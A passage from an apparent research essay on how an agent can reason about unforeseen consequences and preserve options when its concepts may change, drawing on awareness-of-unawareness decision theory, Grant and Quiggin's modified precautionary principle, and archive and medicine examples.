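A person can also suspect that her list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent this with an extra consequence, "none of the above", which has its own probability and utility. In their example, a patient chooses between a medicine that doctors have used for some time and a new one that did better in tests, and either may have unforeseen side effects. A patient who fears the unknown gives "none of the above" a low utility, so she may prefer the older medicine if she thinks it is less likely to surprise her. Discoveries can lower or raise the probability of further surprises. Exploring the Earth lowered it by leaving fewer regions to explore, while discovering DNA's structure raised it by opening up questions nobody had asked.

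This version covers unknown consequences but leaves anticipating unknown acts to future work. An agent using the theory can therefore allow for damage it hasn't thought of, but not for a future invention that would reverse that damage.

### Preserving more than present values require

An agent that expects to change its ontology could preserve more detail than it needs under its present values. Work on preference for flexibility gives this some support. Dekel and colleagues note that Kreps later reinterpreted his theory of choices between menus as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, a person may pay to keep a larger menu even if she can't say what might change her mind.

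But she has to be able to name the options. In 1900 no archivist could have listed "test the DNA in the parchment" as an option. Keeping the parchment preserved that option anyway, while even a very detailed description would have preserved only what its author thought to record. Similarly, a new ontology may draw distinctions inside even the smallest of the agent's cells, and a test of reversibility that used the old cells doesn't cover those distinctions.

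An agent that tried to preserve every distinction that might one day matter would again have no acceptable action. Even waiting would be unacceptable, because parchment decays. Sunstein makes the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against harms before science has fully established them. *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) quotes him as saying that the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

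Grant and Quiggin defend a more limited caution. People who have repeatedly been surprised in some kind of undertaking have inductive grounds to expect more surprises there, even though they can't say what those will be. Where an action is familiar and well understood, they may reasonably treat their list of possibilities as complete. An agent therefore has reason to be more careful with a new chemical than with a broom. Grant and Quiggin find that the strong version of their principle, under which the agent avoids any course open to unfavourable surprises, can be too conservative. Their modified version allows such a course if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. For example, the doctors in Panama could have tried the bowls in one ward first. Emptying the bowls later would not have cured anyone, but fewer patients would have been at risk.

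An agent can't justify this caution by calculating expected results in its own model. Grant and Quiggin point out that the model leaves out the surprises a cautious rule is meant to guard against, so in that calculation the rule can never do better than the action that already looks best. The agent has to rely on its record instead, such as how often it judged an action reversible and later found that it had lost something.

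Even a long record of surprises supports caution only if they were mostly bad. In AXRP, Armstrong waves an arm while holding a mug and says that this might cause a tsunami in three years, or prevent one. He has no reason to expect either, so he ignores both. Option value still gives an agent a reason to keep an object instead of destroying it. But keeping it may also have unknown dangers, such as mould for an archivist who has never heard of it.

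An agent can often limit the loss by preserving a sample. If an archive would save 10 units by pulping all its papers, it could keep a random tenth of them and still save about 9. Future chemists could then test the paper using methods that nobody has invented yet. But the sample would probably not include a specific document that someone later needs, such as a will whose signature a court wants to examine.
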